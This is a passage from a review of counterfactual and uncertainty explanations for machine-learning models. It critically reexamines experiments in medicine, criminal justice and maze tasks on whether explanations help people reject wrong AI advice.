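The sepsis alarm has infinitely many counterfactual explanations, because every pair of values that satisfies 0.05 × heart rate + 0.5 × lactate = 6 lies on the threshold. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) calls this the *Rashomon effect* and notes that it is unclear which counterfactuals to show or how many. Developers often choose one by defining it as the closest.

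That definition is partly arbitrary. If lactate varied more among the hospital's patients, with a median absolute deviation of 2, lowering it by 1 would be a distance of only 0.5. The nearest explanation would then mention lactate instead of heart rate, even though the model and the patient were the same. Wachter and colleagues present their distance measure only as a sensible starting point that developers should adapt to the task.

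Huang and Grote suggest letting people affected by a decision test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. The idea suits clinicians even better. A clinician who suspects that the lactate is really 1.5 could enter that value and see whether the alarm stops. This avoids having to guess which explanation the clinician needs, but it won't help someone who hasn't thought to question the lactate.

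Different models can also give different counterfactuals for the same prediction. A second invented sepsis model might calculate the log-odds as −5.5 + 0.03 × heart rate + lactate. For a heart rate of 100 and a lactate of 3, it also gives log-odds of 0.5 and a risk of 62%. But lowering the heart rate to 90 only reduces the log-odds to 0.2, so the alarm would still sound. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of how equally good models can behave differently, reports that counterfactuals from one model often fail on others.

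This is a serious problem for a loan applicant who spends a year following the explanation, since the bank may have retrained its model by then. Ranges don't necessarily solve it, as Maragno and colleagues prove that a counterfactual can stay valid under any small change in the inputs and still become invalid after a small change in the model. The problem matters less to a clinician checking today's alarm, because the explanation only has to describe the model that raised the alarm. But if two equally accurate models rely on different readings, the clinician shouldn't take either explanation as medical evidence about the patient.

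### Explaining why a model is uncertain

A counterfactual can also explain a model's uncertainty by describing a similar case that the model would be more certain about. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) argue in *Getting a CLUE* that this is more useful than explaining a doubtful prediction, which may well be wrong. In their medical example, a doctor would see which of a patient's features were unusual for the model and could look at those more closely.

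One method uses a neural network that treats its weights as uncertain, so its uncertainty can reflect thin training data as well as noise in the data. Searching directly for an input that the network is more certain about often fails. In a test on an image of a handwritten digit, the search produced what looked like random noise, even though the network was confident about it.

Their method, CLUE, avoids this with a second model that has learned to generate realistic inputs. This model compresses each input into a short list of numbers, z, and can turn any such list back into a full input, g(z). CLUE searches for the z that minimises

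uncertainty about g(z) + distance between g(z) and the real input.

1. The second model compresses the real input to give a starting value for z.
2. It turns z back into a full input, and the main network computes its uncertainty about that input.
3. The search adjusts z to lower the total, and repeats the process up to 35 times.
4. The display highlights the differences between the real input and the final one.

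For the handwritten digit, CLUE produced a plausible digit with a corrected lower part. If the second model can't reproduce some detail of the real input, that detail will differ in the final version, and the display will highlight it even though it didn't cause the uncertainty. Different starting points can give different explanations, and *δ-CLUE* (2021) extends the method to produce varied sets of them.

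Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE with graduate students in machine learning, ten for each type of explanation. Each question showed one case the network was uncertain about and one it was certain about. Students then predicted whether the network would be certain about a third case.

| How the researchers chose the certain case | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| People picked a similar real case | 62.2% |
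| At random | 61.7% |
| One direct step towards lower uncertainty | 52.8% |

The lead over the other methods is large, but the researchers acknowledge that their statistical tests treated answers from the same student as independent. The students predicted the network's uncertainty but never judged whether its answers were right. Knowing which features make a network uncertain could help a doctor decide when to override it, but the study didn't test this.

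### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, start from a question a user might ask: why is the model 70% confident that this employee will leave, and not 40% or less? Their search minimises

d(x, x′) + |U(x′) − T|,

where U is the model's confidence and T is the level in the question. The altered input must move the confidence past T in the direction the user asked about, and the model's answer must stay the same. In one example, the model predicts that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000, with a confidence of 57.8%. If the person were a manager, it would make the same prediction with a confidence of 30.1%.

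These percentages are easy to misread as probabilities. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), defines confidence as U = |2P − 1|, where P is the probability of one of the two answers. A confidence of 57.8% therefore corresponds to a probability of about 79%. The sepsis alarm, with a risk of 62%, would have a confidence of 24%. For that confidence to reach 60%, the patient would need a heart rate of about 118 or a lactate of about 4.8.

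Like other scores based on a model's probabilities, this confidence can also be high for a patient unlike any in the training data. CLUE can detect the uncertainty about such a patient if the network measures it well.

Le and colleagues ran two studies with 90 online participants each, one on predicting income and the other on predicting whether employees would leave their jobs. In each study, 30 people saw no explanation, 30 saw a table of counterfactual examples, and 30 saw a graph of how the model's confidence changed as one input varied. Participants answered ten questions about which of three people the model would be most confident about. They gained one point for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one, and could say they didn't have enough information.

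The table and the graph both significantly improved scores in both studies, with no significant difference between them. Participants also said they trusted the model more with either explanation. The graph raised trust more than the table did in the income study, but not significantly more in the employee study.

The improvement in understanding is less impressive than it sounds, because the group without explanations saw only the three people's details and the model's prediction, which gave them little basis for an answer. Participants who saw explanations could sometimes find the answer there. For example, one question asked about people who differed only in occupation, and the table listed the model's confidence for those same occupations. Some participants declined to answer when the people in the question differed from the example in other ways.

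The written comments also reveal misunderstandings. In the employee study, people who saw the table misread categories 41 times, and in 39 of those cases they assumed that confidence rose or fell steadily with a numbered category such as job level. The graph reduced this mistake to 21 cases, but people who saw it were often unwilling to continue a trend beyond the values shown.

Neither study measured whether people override a wrong model. Participants predicted the model's confidence and never had to decide whether to follow its advice, so the higher trust ratings don't show that they would have made better decisions. Le and colleagues leave the effect on decisions to future work.

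## Experiments on counterfactual explanations and wrong advice

People can learn how a model behaves from a counterfactual explanation and still follow the model when it is wrong. Le and colleagues measured only whether people learned how the model behaves. Several other experiments recorded how people responded to right and wrong outputs, but the one with the most striking improvement had only 17 participants.

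### Scoring the movements of stroke patients

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) asked seven therapists and ten students to assess videos of people recovering from a stroke, each raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. Participants scored how far the patient could move and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, such as by leaning the trunk. The therapists averaged almost 13 years of experience in stroke rehabilitation, and the students had none.

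Participants scored each video, looked at the model's score and an explanation, and then gave a final score. In one condition, they saw a feature-importance explanation, a chart of the three measurements that most influenced the model. In the other, they saw the same chart and a few lines of text with counterfactuals. One counterfactual was that the model's score would drop from 2 (full range of motion) to 0 (limited) if the shoulder and elbow measurements fell to 0.65 and 0.19. Everyone did eight assessments in each condition, and the model was right in three and wrong in five. An expert therapist's scores served as the correct answers.

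Wrong outputs made both the therapists and the students less accurate than they had been before they saw the model's score. Lee and Chew measured this with the F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses and is 100 for perfect answers. On these cases, the therapists lost 8.6 points with feature importance alone and 2.8 points with counterfactuals added. The students lost 18.0 and 14.0 points, respectively.

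The abstract reports that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%. That figure is the net rise in correct decisions (29) divided by all 136 decisions, including those where the model was right. Measuring the change in overreliance requires separating the model's right outputs from its wrong ones. The percentages in this table are calculated by dividing the paper's counts by the number of right or wrong outputs each group saw, and do not appear in the paper itself.

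| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 fewer of 35 (31 points) | 28 fewer of 50 (56 points) |
| Right outputs accepted | 6 fewer of 21 (29 points) | 4 fewer of 30 (13 points) |
| Correct decisions | 5 more of 56 (9 points) | 24 more of 80 (30 points) |

The therapists' acceptance of right and wrong outputs fell by almost the same amount, which looks like a general shift toward accepting fewer outputs. They made more correct decisions only because most of the outputs were wrong. The students' acceptance of wrong outputs fell about four times as far as their acceptance of right ones, which looks like better discrimination between the two. Across both groups, people accepted 39 fewer of the 85 wrong outputs, a drop of 46 percentage points. The 21% figure therefore understates the fall in overreliance, and it leaves out the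 ten right outputs that people also stopped accepting.

The effect on correct decisions depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If it were wrong in 20% of cases and people's acceptance rates changed as they did in the experiment, the therapists would reject about 6 more wrong outputs and 23 more right ones in every 100 cases, making about 17 fewer correct decisions. The students would make about the same number of correct decisions as before. A 20% error rate is more realistic than the experiment's 62.5%, since the model had F1 scores of 93 for range of motion and 79 for compensation when Lee and Chew tested it on patients it had not seen.

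### What seventeen people can show

The therapists' results come from very few decisions. They accepted six fewer right outputs in total, which is less than one per therapist. Even if every decision were independent, the margin of error on each of their two drops would be roughly 20 to 30 points. The data are therefore consistent with a general shift, but also with a real improvement or a decline in telling right outputs from wrong ones. The rise in correct decisions was significant at the 5% level for the students but not for the therapists.

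The students' larger improvement is also odd, because the therapists were much more likely to have information about a case that the model lacked. The students may have had more room to improve because the feature-importance chart misled them more easily.

The students' counts are also hard to reconcile with their F1 scores. With counterfactuals, they accepted 56 points fewer wrong outputs, but their F1 loss from seeing those outputs was only 4 points smaller. The two measures differ partly because someone can reject a wrong score of 2 and then choose a wrong score of 1. The counts also compare final answers, whereas the F1 losses compare each person's answers before and after they saw the model's score. Some of the gap in the counts may therefore have existed before anyone read an explanation, for example if the wrong outputs in one condition were easier to disagree with.

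Participants rated their trust in the system at 73.8 out of 100 with feature importance alone and 45.2 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew point out that the lower rating is closer to the model's accuracy in the experiment (37.5%), and suggest that counterfactuals could help people estimate how accurate a model is. However, with a model this inaccurate, anything that made people more suspicious would have brought their ratings closer to its accuracy. If the model had been right 90% of the time, the same fall in trust would have moved their ratings further from its accuracy.

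Decisions took 75 seconds with counterfactuals and 57 without. Participants also found the system with counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating, and one therapist thought the text "could be more confusing". Confusion alone could make people accept fewer outputs of any kind. The counterfactuals were shown in addition to the chart, so the effect of their content can't be separated from the effect of having more to read. A third condition with equally long text about something else would have helped, as would one with the model's score and no explanation.

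### Larger experiments on reoffending

Wang and Yin (2021) ran a much larger comparison with laypeople in *Are Explanations Helpful?* In one experiment, 782 participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In another, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the first task. For each of 32 cases, participants gave an answer, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. The cases included both high-confidence and low-confidence predictions. Participants saw either no explanation or one of four kinds, including counterfactuals.

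Wang and Yin's three criteria for a good explanation were that it should help people understand the model, recognise when it is uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. On the forest task, which people knew little about, many of the explanations met none of these criteria. On the reoffending task, an explanation of how much each fact raised or lowered the prediction met more of them than the other explanations did. Wang and Yin conclude that counterfactuals did not seem to improve how well people's trust matched the model's accuracy. This null result deserves more weight than the students' improvement in the stroke study, because the experiment had far more participants and included a group that saw no explanation.

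In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) found a more complicated pattern. Their 559 online participants each estimated the risk that 30 real defendants would commit another crime before trial, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some saw only the defendant's profile. The others also saw a model's risk score, with either no explanation or one of four.

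Two of the explanations were counterfactual, each showing three altered profiles that would have moved the defendant from low or medium risk to high risk, or the reverse. The *diverse* version could change any of the model's six inputs. The *selective* version could change only age, number of earlier convictions and whether the charge was a felony. In this table, 0% means people did no better than those without the model, and 100% means they did as well as the model alone.

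| What participants saw with the profile | Share of the gap to the model closed |
|---|---|
| Risk score only | 56% |
| Score and diverse counterfactuals | 45% |
| Score and selective counterfactuals | 38% |
| Score and all features, in order of importance | 54% |
| Score and only the most important features | 47% |

No explanation made people significantly more accurate than the score alone did. But when Ibrahim and colleagues looked only at defendants whom the model had misjudged, people shown diverse counterfactuals did significantly better than people shown only the score. The other three explanations made no significant difference in those cases.

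That could reflect hedging rather than better overriding. The diverse group was slightly less accurate overall, so it probably did worse on the defendants the model had judged correctly, and people who merely hedge would produce the same pattern. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a defendant an 80% risk and a cautious participant changes this to 60%. If the defendant doesn't reoffend, the participant's squared error is 0.36 and the model's is 0.64. If the defendant does reoffend, the errors are 0.16 and 0.04. Because 80% of such defendants reoffend, the participant's average error is higher than the model's (0.20 against 0.16), even though it is much lower whenever the model is "wrong".

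Many of the model's errors were probably of this kind, which nobody could have spotted in advance. The model ranked defendants by risk only modestly well, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so much of what happened was unpredictable from the profile. The improvement was also one significant result among several comparisons, which makes chance a more plausible explanation.

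Participants also used information unrelated to the counterfactuals. The profiles included race, which the model did not use, and participants in every group lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.59 points with diverse counterfactuals and 0.15 points when the score came without an explanation. Some participants wrote that they expected algorithms to be biased, so some departures from the model's advice may have been attempts to correct for bias, regardless of the explanation.

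In the comments, one participant did notice a possible fault in the model from a counterfactual, which showed that the score would have been lower if the defendant had had *more* juvenile charges. Others found the altered profiles, with extreme ages or very long criminal records, too different from the real defendant to be useful. One complained that they showed "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". Another participant lowered the score when a defendant was close to the age at which the model would have given a lower one. That is a reasonable response to an arbitrary cut-off, but a participant can make the same adjustment without any sign that the model is wrong about the defendant.

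### Judges who set the hypotheticals aside

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tested how well eight sitting state court judges in the US handled counterfactuals. Judges might be expected to handle them well, since legal training includes questions such as whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. All eight worked in districts that used the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date.

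The judges read about invented defendants and the system's recommendation, and decided whether to release each one and on what conditions. They then saw a list of single changes to the defendant's record, such as one more missed court date, that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient. They could revise their decision, and they explained their thinking aloud throughout. Each judge completed an average of four or five cases in about an hour.

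At first the judges thought the changes were real updates to the defendant's record, and some were puzzled that the same person now seemed to have both a better record and a worse one. Several wanted to know what the new pending charge was. Outside an experiment, this mistake could lead a judge to detain someone over a conviction that does not exist.

When Yacoby and colleagues explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored the changes and kept their original decisions. They saw their job as deciding about the person in front of them. After the first four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation with concrete examples of how a judge might use the information. Nearly all of the next four judges could then explain what a counterfactual was, but they didn't use the counterfactuals either.

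Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal counterfactuals concern what a person could have done differently, while the ones in their study concerned a past that the defendant could no longer change. One judge did find them useful. If one small change moved the recommendation several steps, this judge would wonder about "the underlying math" and ask questions about the system. The judge might also use the sensitive items to decide what to ask about in a hearing, such as why the defendant had missed an earlier court date. This is close to the guided audit that Wachter and colleagues had in mind, and it requires a hearing in which someone can answer the judge's questions.

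The invented cases had no correct answers, so the interviews can't show whether the judges would have caught errors. They do show that people can mistake a hypothetical conviction in a counterfactual for a real one. Experiments with multiple-choice answers could easily miss this, because a participant who misread the counterfactual without saying so would still choose an answer, and the researcher would count it as a response to the explanation.

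### Predicting the model is a different skill

Many of the favourable results for counterfactuals come from experiments in which people predict what a model will do. That skill can help people decide which inputs to check, but to override a model well they need to know where its rule goes wrong. Someone who had memorised the sepsis formula from the previous section could predict every alarm without knowing which were false.

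Warren, Keane and Byrne tested the first skill in a 2022 experiment in which 127 volunteers predicted the decisions of a simple AI system. People who saw counterfactual explanations predicted better than people who saw none. They did no better than people who saw causal explanations, which gave the reason for a decision without describing an alternative, but they were more satisfied with their explanations and trusted them more. Röber and colleagues cite the experiment both among those that found better understanding and among those that failed to confirm it. Both citations are reasonable, since the result depends on whether counterfactuals are compared with no explanation or with causal explanations.

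Researchers have started to build on results like these as if they were settled. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which examines whether AI models can stand in for people in studies of explanations, uses a fixed human ranking with counterfactual explanations first, causal ones second and no explanation last. But in the experiment by Warren, Keane and Byrne, counterfactual and causal explanations tied on accuracy. Even if a model reproduced the ranking perfectly, a designer could not use that result to learn which explanation leads people to reject wrong advice.

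*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large comparison of explanations for people who work with computer agents, also reports benefits from counterfactuals and shortcomings in confidence scores. According to Röber and colleagues, it found that counterfactuals improved people's performance on the task but not their trust. Critics usually worry that explanations will do the opposite and raise trust without improving performance.

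### Ranges and the choice to hand over a decision

Röber and colleagues tested whether interval counterfactuals, the ranges of values that Maragno and colleagues' method produces, help people more than single-point ones. Their 236 online participants estimated Dutch house prices using a model that explained about 77% of the variation in prices. Participants saw no explanation, a feature-importance explanation, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals.

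The study almost certainly compared different groups of people, although the abstract describes the design as within-subjects, which would mean that each person saw every kind of explanation. The methods section describes random assignment to one of four groups, and the analysis compares those groups. Everyone went through the same three rounds.

1. In 20 cases, participants saw the model's prediction with any explanation and estimated the true price. They then learned the true price.
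2. In 20 more cases, they estimated both the true price and the model's prediction, and saw the answers and the explanation only afterwards.
3. In 30 final cases, they saw only the facts about a house and chose whether the model's estimate or their own should count. A better score raised their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

| Compared with no explanation | Feature importance | Single-point counterfactuals | Interval counterfactuals |
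|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimating the price (round 1) | No significant change | No significant change (p = 0.08) | Smaller |
| Error in predicting the model (round 2) | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Choosing the model (round 3) | No significant change | No significant change | More often |

Röber and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that interval counterfactuals are clearly superior to the other explanations. Direct comparisons of price estimates showed no significant differences between the kinds of explanation, although intervals differed significantly from no explanation and single points did not. In the first round, the estimated benefit was only about a third larger for intervals than for single points.

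They also interpret the smaller errors in the first round as a sign that people with intervals understood the model better. But then those people should have been better at predicting the model's output in the second round, and they were not. A simpler explanation is that they stayed closer to the model's prediction, which was on the screen. People generally made larger errors on their own than when they chose the model, so staying close to it would have improved their estimates even if they didn't understand how it worked.

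Participants relied on the model more in the third round, but they may not have relied on it more appropriately. They chose between themselves and the model before seeing its prediction, so they never overrode a prediction. The paper does not report whether they chose the model more often for houses it priced well than for houses it priced badly, so it does not show that they got better at judging when to rely on it. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the extra trust was justified.

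The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Intervals are estimated to multiply a given person's odds of choosing the model by about 54. An effect this large may mean that many participants decided whether to rely on the model or on themselves, then made the same choice for almost every house. In that case, the intervals affected that general decision, and few participants judged each house separately.

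The effect also disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house. All four groups then chose the model in more than half of cases, with no significant differences between them. People seem to have recognised their disadvantage, although the researchers did not test whether they correctly judged how much the missing facts affected the model.

### Counterfactual images for radiologists

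A counterfactual about an X-ray is difficult to write as text because the inputs are pixels, so researchers generate an altered image in which the feature that led to the diagnosis has shrunk or disappeared. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) turned the change into a short looping video, so a radiologist could watch an enlarged heart return to normal size. If something other than the suspected disease changes, the model probably relied on the wrong feature.

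Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, judged 240 chest X-rays that a model had labelled as abnormal, half of them wrongly. They saw each X-ray once with one of these videos and once with three standard heatmaps, and rated their confidence in the model's prediction from 1 to 5. With the videos, their confidence was 0.15 points higher for correct predictions (p = 0.01) and 0.04 points higher for wrong ones, though the second difference could easily be due to chance.

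Two reports of this experiment differ in emphasis. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) stresses that radiologists became more confident in correct predictions, with only a small increase for wrong ones. In the original report, Cohen and colleagues say they had expected confidence in wrong predictions to fall, and they are concerned that the videos make radiologists overconfident.

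The gap between ratings of correct and wrong predictions, which is the result that matters for overriding, grew by 0.11 points on a five-point scale. With 240 ratings of each kind, the margin of error is about 0.18 points, even if all the ratings are treated as independent. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the videos helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones, though it doesn't rule out a small improvement. It also compared the videos only with heatmaps, so it doesn't show whether either is better than a prediction with no explanation.

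The results looked better for some conditions. When the model reported a mass, the videos raised confidence in correct predictions by 0.25 points and lowered confidence in wrong ones by 0.15. The researchers explain, convincingly, that the model sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs, for a mass, and the video made the mistake obvious by showing the port shrink. One radiologist similarly suspected that the model was diagnosing collapsed lungs from the chest tubes used to treat them. A counterfactual image should expose errors like these, because the radiologist can see at once that the model has used the wrong object. When the model uses the right part of the lung but misclassifies it, the video shows a plausible abnormality disappearing, and the radiologist has no such clue.

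### Thin evidence from clinicians

The most rigorous test of counterfactual medical images, *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022), showed 118 non-experts a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. People who saw counterfactual images understood the model better, trusted it more and were more satisfied than people who saw either of two kinds of heatmap. The study leaves open whether people would reject a wrong diagnosis, and its participants could hardly have done so because non-experts can't read an X-ray.

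In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians were supposed to evaluate explanations. They conclude that example-based explanations, which include counterfactuals, gave the most consistently positive results and showed promise against overreliance. They call the pneumonia experiment the strongest evidence, but note that its participants were not experts.

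The review's own tables show weaker evidence for counterfactuals. Of the five studies it lists that used them, only one explicitly tested whether clinicians would accept wrong advice. That study had ten participants and used a judicial protocol, which is closer to presenting opposing arguments than to stating what would change the model's output.

When all 51 studies and all kinds of explanation are counted together, explanations raised trust more often than they improved safety. Explanations raised trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions on purpose. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

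Part of the difficulty is that researchers often test the images instead of the decisions people make with them. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) generates counterfactual photographs of the retina. To test them, seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers looked at sets of three images and tried to pick out the artificial one. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) proposes another method, meant to help clinicians understand how a model fails, but leaves whether clinicians find the images useful to future work.

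People may not want to see minimal changes. When they create their own counterfactual images, they make broader changes that are more typical of the other category, according to research that Röber and colleagues cite. An older test on bird photographs did highlight the small regions that separate one species from another, such as a beak of a different colour. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reports that the test's 26 participants were right 77.8% of the time with these regions highlighted, 74.3% with an ordinary feature explanation and 71.1% with no explanation. Neither difference was significant at the usual level.

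Realism is still worth testing, because a distorted image would distract a doctor. But a realistic image can make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. If a model mistakes a harmless spot on the retina for disease, a good generator will produce a convincing picture of the same eye without the spot. An ophthalmologist who compares the two will correctly see that the spot caused the model's diagnosis, but will still have to decide whether the spot is harmless.

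## Expertise, timing and the chance to check the answer

An ophthalmologist who knows that the spot on the retina is harmless may recognise a wrong diagnosis once the altered picture shows that the spot caused it. A patient looking at the same two pictures would probably find the diagnosis more convincing. Knowledge is one reason the same explanation can help one person and mislead another. The effect also depends on whether people can check the answer, how much effort that takes, and whether they have formed an opinion before they see the model's.

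### Laypeople and physicians with the same displays

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested the same four displays on 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. The laypeople decided whether photographs of moles showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in photographs of various skin conditions, and could list up to three diagnoses. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to a Columbia DBMI news page, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

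Everyone judged 12 images with and without advice from a model. The advice was right for ten of the laypeople's images and for an average of 9.5 of the physicians'. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one display:

- the prediction with a confidence score
- a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the model
- similar images that had the same label as the prediction
- a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images.

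The researchers gave GPT-4V the other model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it for the reasons, so its text always supported that diagnosis.

| Display | Change in laypeople's accuracy, right advice | Wrong advice | All advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
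| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Participants had only two options, so a 21-point drop in accuracy on wrong advice means they agreed with it 21 points more often. Compared with the basic display, the written explanations increased agreement with right advice by about 5 points and with wrong advice by 6.5, so participants followed the model more in both cases. This raised overall accuracy only because the model was right in ten cases out of twelve. At these rates, the basic display would do better if the model were wrong in more than about 42% of cases. If following wrong advice were nine times as bad as rejecting right advice, that threshold would fall to about 8%. The differences in overall accuracy between displays could be due to chance, but accuracy on wrong advice fell more with written explanations than with the basic display, and that difference was statistically significant.

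Laypeople did not seem to judge the explanations by their content. Three dermatologists rated the quality of every explanation. When the model was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations still raised accuracy 12 points more than heatmaps did. Written explanations for wrong diagnoses applied a genuine warning sign to an ambiguous feature more often than they included invented symptoms, which were rare. In one case the model misclassified an irregular but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. The participants had just read a tutorial that listed such signs, so this must have sounded like good evidence.

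The paper mentions a confidence score only for the basic display, so it is unclear whether the other three displays included one. If they didn't, the missing score may account for some of the extra overreliance among people who saw written explanations.

### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without help, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the basic display and 17.7 with written explanations. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but the difference between that and written explanations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they used, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors.

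The figures don't support a conclusion that strong. Someone who is right about 11.5% of the time can lose only about 11.5 percentage points of accuracy. If a physician replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis, they have followed wrong advice, but their accuracy doesn't change. Counting how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnoses would be a better test.

The physicians also seem to have passed over much correct advice. With the AI, their first diagnosis was right in 33% of cases, while the advice was right in about 79%. Even if all their correct first diagnoses came in cases where the model was right, they would have put its diagnosis first in only about 42% of those cases. When second and third choices counted, they listed the right diagnosis in about 60% of cases, so many of them probably kept the model's answer as a backup.

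Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students. More of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they gave right answers only when the AI was right. This fits the idea that expertise protects people from wrong advice, but a student who knows little dermatology could get all the wrong-advice cases wrong without ever taking the AI's answer, and still be counted as deferential.

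Other studies found mixed effects of expertise. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong mammography advice better than beginners did, but in Lee and Chew's small stroke study, students improved more with counterfactuals than therapists did. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that adding explanations to the predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of them, 34 improved and 20 got worse.

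The one apparent benefit of written explanations for physicians was a better match between confidence and accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. The p-value of 0.010 implies that the first figure comes from about 26 data points, presumably one per physician. If so, it shows that more accurate physicians tended to be more confident, but not that a given physician felt surer about right diagnoses than about wrong ones, which is what would help physicians override a wrong model. Among laypeople, written explanations of wrong predictions worsened the match between confidence and accuracy.

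In the Columbia article, Xu suggests that experts compare an explanation with what they already know, while less experienced users treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence. The experiment did not test this idea directly, but the idea agrees with a broader theory about when explanations help.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that an accurate account of how the model reached its answer is not enough.

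Their clearest example is a maze. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Someone who sees only this answer must trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the route, they can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall confirms the answer. A route that crosses a wall shows that the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out.

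Most decisions in these experiments are harder to check than a maze solution. An AI that wrongly labels a hostile film review as positive can highlight "the special effects wowed me", which is in the review and is positive. The highlight explains why the AI chose that label but doesn't show that the label is wrong. Fok and Weld call this case "plausible but wrong". In the opposite case, the model is right for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. Even if they avoid that mistake, they still have to solve the problem from scratch.

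Being able to check a model's answers can make even a poor model useful. In one of their examples, a person working alone sorts 80% of images correctly, while an AI is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and sort the other images themselves, reaching 82% accuracy (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). A colleague who is right 50% of the time alone would reach 55% in the same way. Both recognise every wrong AI answer, but the colleague's own answer is wrong half the time.

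To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judge that explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, predictions and confidence scores without an explanation produced the same benefit. However, Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Most of the 29 tasks used feature-importance explanations and none used counterfactuals, so the list is weak evidence about counterfactuals.

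The theory also helps to explain the difference between laypeople and physicians. Fok and Weld note that people can verify an answer only if they know enough to recognise a correct one. A dermatologist who is told that a mole's border is irregular can compare it with thousands of remembered moles, while a layperson can see that the border is uneven but can't tell whether it is uneven enough to matter.

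### When checking is worth the effort

People who are able to check an answer may still not bother. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that they weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that overreliance is often the result of this choice. In a simplified version of their argument, a person should

**check when q × A > c,**

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, A is the cost of following wrong advice, and c is the cost of checking. This assumes that a check always finds the error and leads to the right answer.

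Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, drawing the AI's route on the maze reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not in those of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Small mazes are so easy to solve that a drawn route saves little effort. In an exploratory analysis, the route also improved accuracy in the large mazes. Most of the advice was right, so people who simply trusted all of it less would probably have become less accurate.

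The second experiment replaced the drawing with written directions such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information but were tedious to follow, and they did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. In the third, the AI's route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody followed the wrong advice. However, only 15 people saw this version, and each got just three wrong suggestions. The blue line is also as unrealistic as the perfectly placed hedges in the puzzle game.

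In the fourth experiment, people followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. By the rule above, checking advice that is wrong 20% of the time is worth an average of 10 cents when the reward is 50 cents, and a fifth of a cent when it is 1 cent. In the last experiment, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

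The account implies that people have less reason to check advice from a more accurate model. If the advice were wrong only 2% of the time, a check would be worth 1 cent even with the larger reward, and most people could reasonably stop checking. Overreliance, measured as the share of wrong advice that people accept, could then be close to 100% without anyone being careless.

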